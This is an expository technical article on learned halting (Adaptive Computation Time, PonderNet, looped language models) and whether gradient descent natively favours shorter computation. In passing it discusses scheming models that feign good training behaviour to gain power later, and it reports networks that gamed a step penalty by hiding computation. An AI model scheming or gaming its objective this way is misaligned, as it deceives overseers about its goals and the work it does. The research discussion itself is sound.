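# Learned halting in neural networks, and whether training reduces computation when nothing asks it to

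## Networks that decide when to stop, and the question of a native speed prior

Learned halting is a family of machine learning methods that let a neural network vary how much computation it uses on each input. The network repeats one stage of processing, and after each repetition a small trained component determines whether to continue or give the answer. Most networks do the same amount of computation on easy and hard inputs. Researchers have built halting into recurrent networks, image classifiers and language models, usually to reduce computation or to let a network run longer on the inputs that need it.

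The same designs bear on the question of whether gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all modern training, has a native speed prior, meaning an inherent bias towards fast computation. Designers often add a penalty for each repetition to the quantity that training minimises, so it is unsurprising if the number of repetitions then falls. It is much less obvious what happens without the penalty. If networks still learned to stop sooner, the bias would have to come from gradient descent itself.

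### Training, depth and the halting unit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually begins with random weights and a set of examples with known correct answers. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Designers may add other terms to the loss, and the sum is the training objective. A quantity that neither appears in the objective nor affects anything in it does not influence the weights through the gradient.

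A neural network passes its input through a series of transformations called layers, and its depth is the number of layers applied in sequence. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) treats depth as the obvious measure of a network's computation time. Each layer normally has its own weights, so adding depth adds parameters. But a network can also apply one layer, or one block of layers, repeatedly with the same weights, and then extra depth adds no parameters. Recurrent networks do this, as do looped transformers, which reuse a block of the architecture that underlies today's language models. Each application of the repeated part is called a step or, in a looped language model, also a loop. Sharing weights across steps matters for any study of running time because, as Graves points out, separate weights for each step would make it harder to distinguish a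 longer computation from a bigger network.

Extra steps can make a network much more accurate at finding the parity of a 64-bit string, which means telling whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so a network that ignores part of the input can do no better than chance. A person would go through the string bit by bit, keeping track of whether the count of ones so far was odd or even. Graves instead gave a small network the whole string at once. It got almost 40% of cases wrong in a single pass (guessing gets 50% wrong) and fewer than 5% wrong when it could take repeated steps with a modest penalty for them.

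Somebody or something has to choose the number of steps. In a network with learned halting the choice falls to the halting unit, a small extra output that reads the network's internal state after each step and produces a number between 0 and 1. Papers on looped models call it an exit gate. In the plainest design the number after step n, written h_n, is the probability of stopping there, given that the network has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is then

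p_n = h_n × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(n−1)).

If the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 after the first three steps, for instance, the probabilities of stopping at those steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.36, with 0.04 left over for later steps. The probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on make up the halting distribution. Gradient descent adjusts the halting unit's weights along with the rest of the network's.

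A ponder cost is a term in the objective that grows with the number of steps. The simplest is the number of steps multiplied by a constant that the designer picks. Some training set-ups have an implicit ponder cost, which penalises late stopping but isn't presented as a penalty on computation. For example, they may pull the halting distribution towards a chosen distribution that favours early steps. Steps go unpenalised only when the objective has neither an explicit nor an implicit ponder cost.

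### Inductive bias

Training data never determine a single solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a function that maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations. One is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. Another is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which sends 0 to 9. Both fit the observations equally well, so if a learner predicts 0 rather than 9, that preference must come from something other than the data.

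That preference is its inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. These tendencies can be quite consistent. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes networks trained to separate two classes of objects that differ in both colour and shape. When the experimenters swap the colours, they always find that the networks learned to classify by colour, although shape would have worked equally well in training.

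Ebtekar and colleagues show that every learner needs a bias, and that its first bias cannot come from experience, because learning from experience already requires one. Gradient descent must therefore favour some solutions over others. Whether it favours fast ones is an open question.

There is better evidence for a bias towards simplicity than for one towards speed. Ebtekar and colleagues collect several signs that networks lean towards functions with short descriptions, including a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. But their analysis leaves out the trade-off between computing time and learning from few examples, and a short description can take a very long time to run. Parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, shows how a short description can be slower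 than a long one. A short program can find the parity of a 64-bit string by flipping a switch at each 1, but it has to go through all 64 bits. A table of the answers for every possible string would need only one lookup, but it would have more than 18 quintillion entries.

### The speed prior, from Levin to the alignment literature

The formal theory of speed priors grew out of the theory of simplicity. Ray Solomonoff's prior from the 1960s assigns a probability to every string of symbols according to the programs that print it. A program p of length |p| bits contributes 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves its weight, and its running time makes no difference. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, brings time in. In the notation of Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, it is

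Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the time that program p takes to produce the string x and the logarithm has base 2. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A program of 100 bits that runs for 2^30 steps scores 130, and loses to one of 120 bits that needs only 2^5 steps and scores 125.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this measure into a probability distribution. He introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000), a work about which computable universe an observer should expect to inhabit, and later devoted a conference paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002). The construction runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length l ≤ i gets 2^(i − l) instructions, so each phase takes roughly twice as long as the previous one, and the prior gives it half the probability. The prior assumes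 that whatever generates the data has limited computing resources. Specifically, Schmidhuber (2003) postulates in *The New AI* that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

Filan and colleagues later proposed a more direct variant, in which each program contributes 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x). They also showed that Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a sum of terms 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x). Shortening a program by one bit therefore offsets a fourfold increase in running time in the original and a doubling in the variant. Both distributions favour short, fast programs, but they penalise running time only mildly. Under Levin's measure, a program that takes the 64 turns of the parity switch scores only six bits higher than one of the same length that finishes in one turn. A ponder cost proportional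 to the number of steps also penalises slowness, but it penalises long computations far more heavily, so a network trained under one does not approximate Schmidhuber's prior.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, use the term "speed prior" more loosely. In the essay *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a training process has a speed prior if it favours programs that use less computation, and the term isn't tied to a particular formula. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* lists speed as an alternative to simplicity and measures it by the number of steps a network would take on an average input if it were rewritten as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). One commenter on the survey *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* found the usage confusing and suggested writing "a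 speed prior" instead of "the speed prior". The commenter also asked about research indicating that gradient descent on deep networks already has a bias towards minimal depth.

That last remark concerns a native speed prior, whereas much of the alignment discussion concerns speed priors that designers would impose through penalties or limits on computation. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that a scheming model, which performs well in training in order to gain power later, must do extra reasoning that other models can skip. This counts against schemers in every training run if gradient descent favours speed even when speed isn't rewarded. Otherwise, the argument applies only where the extra reasoning lowers reward or designers penalise it.

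### Why ordinary networks cannot settle it

The designer of an ordinary network fixes its running time. A language model with 48 layers sends every token (a word or a piece of one) through all 48, however easy or hard the token is to predict. If gradient descent were biased toward quick solutions and found weights that finished the work by layer 20, the remaining 28 layers would still run, passing the answer along, and the running time would not change. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can vary the length of the text, but each token still goes through every layer.

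One could also look for a speed prior in the kind of function the weights compute, instead of in running time. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It relates a measure of the size of their parameters to the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. The relation is loose, since minimising the measure only guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. Each gate in such a circuit operates once per input, so a circuit with few gates also does little computation. If training produced small circuits, an observer could not easily tell whether it had favoured simplicity or economy of computation.

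*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) analyses looped transformers with a halting neuron and weights stored at fixed precision. The smallest total weight size such a network needs to compute a function grows in proportion to the length of the shortest program for that function, divided by the logarithm of that length. The formula does not include running time. Standard training often includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, but this result gives no general reason to expect smaller weights to mean fewer steps. The theorem describes the smallest possible weights, though, and does not establish whether gradient descent reaches them. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly note that practical training may not minimise Jacot's measure.

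### Three predictions for free steps

With a halting unit, training can change how many steps a network runs, and experimenters can count those steps. If the training loss doesn't penalize extra steps, the number of steps per input could rise, fall or stay the same during training.

The amount of computation a network uses could fall during training. A native speed prior predicts that, among solutions with the same loss, gradient descent ends up at those that stop sooner, even though no term in the objective rewards stopping early.

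The number of steps a network takes could also drift during training. If gradient descent is indifferent to running time, the number of steps at the end of training should depend on accidents such as the initial weights, the initial setting of the halting unit and the order of the examples. Some training runs would end with the network taking more steps than it did at the start, and others with it taking fewer.

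The amount of computation could instead rise. Graves expected an unconstrained network to keep computing "for as long as possible", because it cannot be wrong until it answers. He gave this as a reason for introducing a ponder cost, but every setting in his experiments included one, so they did not test the prediction. His reasoning is also a little odd, since a network that must eventually answer gains nothing from delay alone. A more convincing reason to expect a rise is that extra steps let the network compute a better answer, as they do for parity.

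A change in the number of steps during training doesn't by itself show whether a network has a native speed prior. The number may fall because extra steps make the answer worse, for instance by disturbing a result that was already correct, in which case the loss explains the fall without a speed prior. The number may also rise despite a weak speed prior, if the gain in accuracy outweighs it. A better test is a task on which, past a certain point, further steps neither help nor hurt. If a looped network could solve parity equally well in 8 steps or in 30, a native speed prior would bring it close to 8 from most starting points, while a network with no such prior that started near 30 would have no particular tendency to use fewer.

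## What gradient descent does to a halting unit when steps are free

Whether the looped parity network would settle near 8 steps depends on how training changes its halting unit. For a given set of losses, calculus determines the direction of that change. The simplest objective with free steps is the expected loss

L = p_1 l_1 + p_2 l_2 + … + p_N l_N,

where l_n is the loss if the network answers after step n, p_n is the probability that it stops there, and N is the largest number of steps allowed. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, build their objective on this sum, and so do Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Ouro models. Both teams add a second term that depends only on the halting distribution. Training with a fixed number of steps is a special case, as Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026),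 in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, note. One of the probabilities then equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

### How the stopping probabilities change

Suppose each step has its own adjustable score z_n, or logit, and p_n is proportional to e^(z_n). Raising z_n slightly raises p_n at a rate of p_n(1 − p_n) and lowers every other probability p_m at a rate of p_m p_n. Multiplying these rates by the losses and adding them up gives the gradient

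∂L/∂z_n = p_n (l_n − L).

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit of step n rises if that step's loss is below the current average and falls if it is above. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for reinforcement learning, in which a program picks actions to earn rewards. There the gradient is the probability of an action times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. The sign is reversed because training raises rewards and lowers losses.

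Most halting units output the conditional probability h_n instead. Let a_n be its logit, and let C_n be the expected loss if the network continues past step n. A network that has reached step n has an expected loss of h_n l_n + (1 − h_n) C_n, and differentiating gives

∂L/∂a_n = p_n (1 − h_n)(l_n − C_n).

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign of the last one determines whether the halting probability rises or falls. It rises only if stopping now gives a lower loss than continuing does on average.

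Neither formula has a term for running time. The number n only labels a step, and reversing the labels would leave the first formula unchanged. The order of the steps matters in the second formula, but only because it determines which losses come later. Graves averages the steps' outputs instead of their losses, which gives a different gradient, but the only term for running time in that gradient comes from the ponder cost.

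### An example with four steps

In this example, a network has losses of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 after its four steps and stops at each with probability 0.25, so its expected loss is 1.3. The table shows the gradient on each logit without a ponder cost and with a ponder cost of 0.01 per step.

| Step | Loss | Gradient with free steps | Gradient with a charge of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.175 | 0.17125 |
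| 2 | 1.2 | −0.025 | −0.02625 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.075 | −0.07375 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.075 | −0.07125 |

When steps carry no penalty, training moves probability away from step 1 and treats steps 3 and 4 identically, even though step 4 takes a third more computation. The small penalty breaks the tie in favor of step 3, and continued training would move nearly all the probability there if the losses stayed fixed. Mei and colleagues prove that gradient descent on such logits always converges to the best option when the rewards are fixed, and that the shortfall after t weight updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

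The halting-unit formula gives a similar result. Stopping at step 1 has a loss of 2.0, while continuing has an average loss of 1.07, so gradient descent lowers h_1. At step 2, stopping has a loss of 1.2 and continuing has a loss of 1.0, so h_2 falls too. The overall probability of stopping at step 2 still rises at first, because more runs get that far. At step 3, both options have a loss of 1.0, so the gradient there is zero.

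How training divides probability among tied steps depends on the starting probabilities. If these are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradients on the logits of steps 3 and 4 are −0.09 and −0.06, so step 3 extends its lead. If the last two probabilities are swapped, step 4 extends its lead instead. With a separate halting logit for each step, the split between steps 3 and 4 would not change. A network could therefore prefer the earlier of two equally good steps after training because it already preferred that step at the start.

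Real halting units use the same weights at every step, and many also add a constant, called a bias, to every logit. The gradient on the bias is the sum of the gradients on the logits at each step, which in this example is 0.175 + 0.033 + 0 = 0.208. Training therefore lowers the bias, which makes the network less likely to stop at step 3 as well, although stopping there does no harm. The unit's other weights can correct for this only if the network's internal state differs once the answer is ready. If the halting unit had only a bias, training would lead the network to run all four steps, even with the penalty of 0.01, because any chance of stopping at step 3 would also create a chance of stopping at step 1.

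For the parity network, the formulas predict that halting probability will move away from the steps before the eighth, where the answer is still poor. They don't predict that it will concentrate at step 8 rather than at step 20, and the shared bias makes overshooting likely.

### When later steps are worse

Extra steps do not always help, especially early in training. A block of layers with random weights can scramble its input, and applying it again can scramble it further. Even a trained block may fail to cope with its own output. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, took Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary pretrained language model, and ran its whole stack of layers three times in a row. After an initial phase in which the gaps were wider, the losses after the second and third loops stayed about 0.01 and 0.02 nats above the loss after the first. (A nat is the unit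 of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.)

Suppose the four losses are 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6, again with equal probabilities. The average is 5.3 and the gradients are −0.075, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.075. Probability moves towards step 1, and the number of steps falls solely because the earlier steps have lower losses.

Training can also favour stopping early when a later step has the lowest loss. Suppose the losses at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8, and a network that reaches step 2 stops there nine times out of ten. Continuing past step 1 then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.34, which is worse than the 1.0 from stopping at once, so training raises h_1. Training also lowers h_2, which would eventually make continuing worthwhile, but the gradient on h_2 shrinks as fewer runs reach step 2.

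Recovery from a lopsided halting distribution can be slow for the same reason. If continuing would lower the loss by 0.2, the gradient on the logit of h_1 is 0.05 when h_1 is 0.5 and about 0.002 when h_1 is 0.99. Mei and colleagues give a similar example with three actions. When the best action has probability 2ε, the gradient's length is at most 3ε, even though the average reward is more than half a point below the best. The slowdown may be milder in most of these studies, since they use the optimiser Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size.

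### Steps that lose probability stop improving

So far the losses have been fixed. In a real network they change, because the same objective trains the shared weights that produce the answers. If θ stands for those weights, their gradient, holding the halting probabilities constant, is

p_1 ∂l_1/∂θ + p_2 ∂l_2/∂θ + … + p_N ∂l_N/∂θ.

Each step's loss affects the shared weights in proportion to the probability of stopping there. If that probability is 0.01, reducing the step's loss lowers the objective by only a hundredth of the reduction. The step's answers then improve slowly or get worse, its loss ends up above the average, and the halting unit moves more probability to other steps. Gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best option, because which option is best depends on how much training each step has had.

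Marchenko and colleagues observed this in another of their Qwen conversions. The halting unit put very little probability on the second of three loops, and the loss for answers read out after that loop climbed to about 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 151,936 possible tokens would give a loss of 11.9 nats. The second loop still ran, and the third still built on its result, but that result was barely trained to be readable as an answer. The team fixed this by spreading 5% of the weight on the losses evenly over the three loops, so that each always had a weight of at least 0.0167. The second loop's loss then stayed low.

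The feedback favours whichever loop has the lowest loss. Zhu and colleagues describe it pulling towards the last loop, because deeper loops usually start with lower losses and then also receive more of the training. Marchenko and colleagues saw halting units collapse to the first loop early in training, when that loop had the lowest loss.

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained 140-million-parameter models with up to eight loops. They weighted each loop's loss by its halting probability and varied the strength of a penalty that pulled the halting distribution towards early loops. When made to answer after a single loop, the model with the weak penalty had a loss of 1.71 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.32 for a model with a penalty ten times stronger and 1.38 for a model without a halting unit, trained with randomly chosen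 numbers of loops. The weakly penalised model's early answers were poor because training had concentrated on the late ones. After all eight loops it was slightly the best of the three, at 1.20 against 1.22 for the others.

The halting distribution can therefore push the shared weights to produce answers sooner, even without a ponder cost. Consider a yes-or-no task in which a guess has a loss of 0.69 and a correct, confident answer has a loss of almost 0. If the network stops at each of four steps with equal probability, having the answer ready one step earlier lowers the expected loss by 0.69/4, or about 0.17, which is much larger than the ponder cost of 0.01 in the earlier example. The halting unit can remove this incentive by moving its probability to later steps, but until it does, earlier answers lower the expected loss. Researchers who found that a network's answers were ready early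 would have to rule out this effect before attributing the result to a native speed prior.

The gradient on the halting unit does not entirely rule out such a prior. Short chains of computation might, for instance, be easier to learn by gradient descent than long ones, because the training signal from a late answer has to pass back through every earlier application of the block. The shared weights would then solve parity by step 8 even though a slower method would have done as well. The halting unit would still have no gradient favouring any step from 8 onwards over another, so its stopping times might not reveal the effect. Experimenters could look for it by reading out an answer after every step and measuring the loss at each. They would also need to train with all the weight on a late step, so that the objective did not reward earlier answers.

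### What a KL term adds

Designers often prevent collapse by adding a KL term, which penalises the distance between the halting distribution and a chosen prior distribution. The objective becomes

p_1 l_1 + … + p_N l_N + β × [p_1 ln(p_1/π_1) + … + p_N ln(p_N/π_N)],

where π_n is the prior probability of stopping at step n and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot lower the total, so l_n + β ln(p_n/π_n) must have the same value for every step. Solving for p_n gives

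p_n proportional to π_n × e^(−l_n/β).

The best halting distribution is therefore the prior, reweighted in favour of steps with low loss. It puts nearly all the probability on the step with the lowest loss when β is very small, and is close to the prior when β is very large. With a uniform prior, the penalty amounts to a reward for entropy, or spread. Mei and colleagues prove that in this case gradient descent converges to the best distribution when the losses are fixed. It also converges much faster than it does to the single best step without the penalty.

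For the earlier losses of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, with β = 0.1, the best distribution under a uniform prior puts almost nothing on step 1, 0.06 on step 2 and 0.47 on each of steps 3 and 4. If the prior instead halves with each step, the probabilities for steps 2, 3 and 4 become 0.15, 0.56 and 0.28. The network is then twice as likely to stop at step 3 as at step 4, even though the answers are equally good. Changing β would not alter that ratio.

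A geometric prior, in which each step's probability is r times the previous step's, acts as an implicit ponder cost. Expanding the logarithm splits the KL term into a reward for entropy and a penalty of β ln(1/r) per step. With r = 1/2 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 per step, about seven times the explicit penalty in the earlier example.

Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior because it favours no particular depth. It does not penalise extra steps, but it can still shorten a computation. If the answers were equally good after each of four loops, the best halting distribution would be an even spread, and a network that had always stopped at the fourth loop would drop to an average of 2.5. The strength of the penalty for departing from the prior also matters. In *CHASE*, a 2026 study of looped models built from state-space layers (an alternative to the transformer), too small an entropy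 reward could collapse the halting distribution, and too large a one could override what the halting unit had learned.

Wu and colleagues used a geometric prior in which each loop was three quarters as likely as the one before, giving a mean of 3.1 loops. With β = 0.01, this amounts to a penalty of about 0.003 nats per loop. Despite this penalty, the expected number of loops in one run rose from about 3.0 to 4.9 after 1,500 updates and 5.6 after 9,000. By the end of training, going from six loops to eight lowered that model's loss by 0.13 bits per byte, which is at least 0.04 nats per token for each extra loop, more than ten times the penalty.

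### A halting unit with small weights

A network may also stop early because its halting unit has hardly learned anything. The unit multiplies the network's internal state by a set of weights, adds the bias if it has one, and converts the result, the logit a, to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−a)). If the weights and bias are all zero, a is zero and the halting probability is 0.5 at every step. With four loops, and the leftover probability going to the last, the halting distribution is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the mean is 1.9 loops. With a limit of eight or eighty loops, the mean would still be just under 2.

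Weight decay could bring a halting unit to this state, because the loss supplies hardly any gradient to oppose it when further steps neither help nor hurt. Marchenko and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter looped model with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003 over 100,000 updates. Under that schedule, a weight subject to decay but receiving no gradient would shrink to about a fifth of its original size. If the halting unit had started with a strong tendency to continue, the average number of steps would fall as its weights shrank, even with no ponder cost and no gain in accuracy. This effect is derived from the training settings and is not a reported finding.

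The effect of weight decay also depends on the training set-up. Designers often exempt biases from weight decay, so as the other weights shrink toward zero, the bias alone comes to determine the halting probability. Wu and colleagues write their halting unit without a bias, so zero weights would give a halting probability of exactly 0.5. In the Qwen conversions, Marchenko and colleagues applied weight decay only to the main layers and their adapters, not to the halting unit.

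The starting value of the bias can have a larger effect than weight decay. Graves started it at 1 to keep computations short early in training, which gives a halting probability of 0.73 when the other weights contribute little. His method adds up these outputs until they reach 0.99, so the network would begin by stopping after two steps. *CHASE* (2026) started the bias at −2, for a halting probability of 0.12. With the ordinary halting distribution over four loops, an untrained unit would average 3.3 loops at that bias, compared with 1.4 at a bias of 1. Where the loss is nearly flat across steps, this gap could last through training, and the network that started at 1.4 would appear to have learned to halt early.

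How researchers count steps can hide or exaggerate the effect. Many looped models stop once the accumulated halting probability passes a threshold. With zero weights and four loops, the total after the third loop is 0.875, so under a 90% threshold the network runs all four loops even though the average implied by its halting probabilities is 1.9. A better clue is whether those probabilities vary with the input. They usually would if a halting unit had learned when answers were ready, but one with negligible weights gives the same probabilities for easy and hard inputs. Repeating the training from several starting biases, with weight decay switched off for the halting unit, would show whether the stopping time came from the set-up or from gradient descent itself.

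## Adaptive Computation Time: an explicit charge for every step

Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) explicitly penalizes every step through a "ponder cost". When networks trained with this penalty use fewer steps, the penalty is enough to explain the reduction. Runs with a tiny penalty or none are more informative, but they are harder to interpret than they look because ACT's gradient carries no information about steps the network has not run.

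### From halting outputs to a number of steps

ACT was designed for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item, but a network with ACT can repeat the update several times before moving on. A flag in the input marks the first step on each item, so the network can distinguish a repeated step from a new item identical to the previous one.

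In ACT the halting unit's outputs h_1, h_2 and so on are shares of a total rather than conditional probabilities. The network adds them up and stops at the first step where the sum reaches 1 − ε, with ε set to 0.01 in all the experiments. In Graves's notation, N is the number of steps the network actually runs on an item, and M is the most it may run. The last step's share is not its own halting output but the remainder,

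R = 1 − (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_(N−1)),

which makes the shares add up to 1. If the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the running total is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.6. The network stops after three steps, and the shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The small constant ε is there so that a network can stop after a single step, since the halting unit never outputs exactly 1.

ACT averages the outputs of all N steps, weighted by their shares, and does the same with the internal states it carries forward. Graves chose averaging over picking one step at random because random choices make the gradient noisy. The method assumes that a mixture of two internal states means something in between the two. He thought this a mild assumption, partly because he expected training to end with nearly all the weight on one step.

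Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, trained image classifiers with ACT and then made them answer from a single step, the first whose halting output exceeded 0.5. Accuracy fell by at least 5%, so the networks had been relying on ACT's weighted average of the outputs from all steps. Averaging can also make extra steps useful when no step improves on the one before, because the mean of several imperfect answers is often better than any one of them.

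### The charge and its gradient

The ponder cost for one item is N + R, which is 3.3 in the example. ACT adds up these costs over the sequence, multiplies the sum by a constant τ (tau) and adds the result to the loss.

Because N is a whole number, a slight change in the halting outputs usually doesn't change it but occasionally makes it jump. Gradient descent can't use such a quantity, so Graves treats N as a constant and reduces only R. An earlier version of his paper wrongly described the penalty as smooth, and colleagues pointed out the jumps. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), which penalizes the expected step instead, also notes that ACT's penalty is differentiable only through R.

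Figurnov and colleagues plot the cost for a network whose second, third and fourth halting outputs are all 1/3. Calculated from the formula, the cost falls from 4.33 to 3.01 as h_1 rises from 0 to just under 0.66, then drops to 2.34 at the next small increase. This drop and an earlier one like it make up two thirds of the total fall, and the gradient includes neither. The method still shortens computations, because reducing R means raising the earlier halting outputs, and once these add up to 0.99 the network no longer runs the last step.

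For any step n before the last, the gradient of the training objective J is

∂J/∂h_n = g_y · (y_n − y_N) + g_s · (s_n − s_N) − τ,

where y_n and s_n are the output and the internal state after step n, and g_y and g_s are the gradients of the loss with respect to their averages. For the last step the gradient is zero. Raising h_n moves weight from the last step to step n, and the first two terms give the effect of that move on the loss. The third term is the charge. It pushes all the earlier halting outputs upwards equally.

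If τ is zero, only the loss terms remain. Suppose a parity network has the right answer after step 8 and repeats it unchanged until step 30. The difference y_n − y_N is zero from step 8 onwards, and the term for internal states drops out because parity has no later items. The loss therefore produces no gradient towards stopping at step 8 rather than step 30, as with the expected loss.

Unlike the expected loss, ACT's equation compares each step with step N, the last one the network ran, so a network that stops after two steps gets no signal about whether a third would have helped. Training can lengthen the computation only indirectly. If the second output is better than the first, h_1 falls, and the total may then drop below 0.99 and let a third step run. A network may therefore stay at two or three steps because it lacks information about later ones, which an observer could mistake for a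 preference for speed. Graves's starting bias of 1 adds to this risk because every network then begins at about two steps.

### Networks that lowered the charge and kept computing

Charging for the expected number of steps looks more natural, but Graves reports in a footnote that networks trained this way learned to "cheat". The expected number of steps is smooth, and is the mean of the halting distribution obtained by treating each h_n as a conditional probability of stopping. The networks set h_1 just below the threshold for stopping, kept the following halting outputs at zero, and raised the halting output again only when they had finished computing. The final step then had a tiny weight in the average of the outputs, but the networks made its output large enough to dominate that average.

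For example, suppose h_1 is 0.98, the next eighteen halting outputs are 0, and h_20 is 1. The probability of stopping is 0.98 at step 1 and 0.02 at step 20, so the expected number of steps is 1.38, but the network runs 20 steps. If its output at step 20 is 500 times as large as at step 1, the late output contributes about ten times as much to the average as the early one. The charge that Graves adopted would be 20.02 in this case.

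The trick works only because ACT averages outputs. If training averaged the losses instead, the poor answer at step 1 would get 98% of the weight, however large the later output was. Figurnov and colleagues describe the same failure in deep networks with several halting units, and avoid it by training with random stopping decisions. They also show that ACT's penalty on steps corresponds to a geometric prior on the number of steps. When τ is 0.01, each additional step is about 1% less likely than the one before, and when τ is zero, the prior is flat.

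The footnote gives no step counts or error rates, so it is only weak evidence about speed priors. It does show that training reduced the quantity in the objective without reducing the computation it was supposed to measure. A strong native speed prior would have worked against such solutions, although the extra steps presumably also improved the answers.

### What happened as the charge fell

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and on text from Wikipedia. For each task he tried many values of τ, from 0.0001 to 1 on the artificial tasks and from 0.001 to 1 on the text, where lower values made training too slow. At each value he trained 20 networks from different random weights. The cap M was 100 steps per item, except in the addition task, where it was 20.

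In the parity task, extra steps greatly improved accuracy at every charge τ of 0.03 or less. Networks trained with a lower τ learned faster and made fewer mistakes, but they also took more steps, and their running times varied widely. Graves concluded that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times. At intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits, and it grew more steeply as τ fell. Some of the networks with the lowest τ needed far more steps once there were more than about 32 relevant bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient algorithm.

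We would expect this spread if running time barely affected which solutions gradient descent finds. The networks had the same architecture, task and time penalty, and differed in their random starting weights and the examples they saw. If gradient descent had a strong native speed prior, the slow networks should have moved towards the solutions that the fast ones had found. They had plenty of time to do so, since training lasted for a million iterations on each of 16 parallel threads.

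In the logic task, a network received two bits and up to ten logic gates to apply in turn, and had to carry the result over to the next item. The error was around 20% without ACT and almost zero for τ of 0.01 or less. Running times again varied widely when τ was low. Many of the networks with the lowest τ averaged five or six steps, which is about the mean number of gates and so about the minimum for a network that computes one gate per step. But some networks spent more than ten steps on an item with a single gate, far more than the task required.

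In the sorting task, the network read between 2 and 15 numbers one at a time and then had to give their order. ACT cut the error from about 12% to about 6% at the best τ, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. The best networks took most of their extra steps near the end of the list, when they could make most of the comparisons.

Addition was the exception to the rule that a lower charge speeds up learning. Networks had to keep a running total of up to five numbers with up to five digits each. They solved the task at every τ, and those with higher charges needed fewer training examples. The most efficient networks, which had the highest charges, used about one additional step per digit, as in long addition by hand. Graves doesn't explain why they learned faster. Short computations may be easier to train, which could in principle produce a speed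 prior without any charge. But the networks with low charges learned longer computations, even though they could have learned the same short ones.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the parity and addition experiments with a higher learning rate and without parallel training. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

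| τ | Parity: average steps | Parity solved | Addition: average steps | Addition solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | No | 1.01 | No |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | Yes | 5.08 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 2.03 | Yes | 6.74 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 2.04 | Yes | 11.91 | No |

On addition, the number of steps more than doubled as the charge fell to a tenth of its original value. Fojo and colleagues also solved the task with networks fixed at three steps per item, so ACT used more steps than it needed even with a charge of 0.01. On parity, the number of steps levelled off at two. That was enough to solve the task, but a network with a starting bias of 1 also begins at two steps, so the network may have learned to use only the steps it needed, or its halting unit may have barely changed during training.

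Too many steps can also reduce accuracy. When Fojo and colleagues fixed the number of repetitions at a high value, accuracy sometimes rose and then fell later in training, perhaps because the gradients had become unstable. If long computations are unstable, the task loss alone will discourage them.

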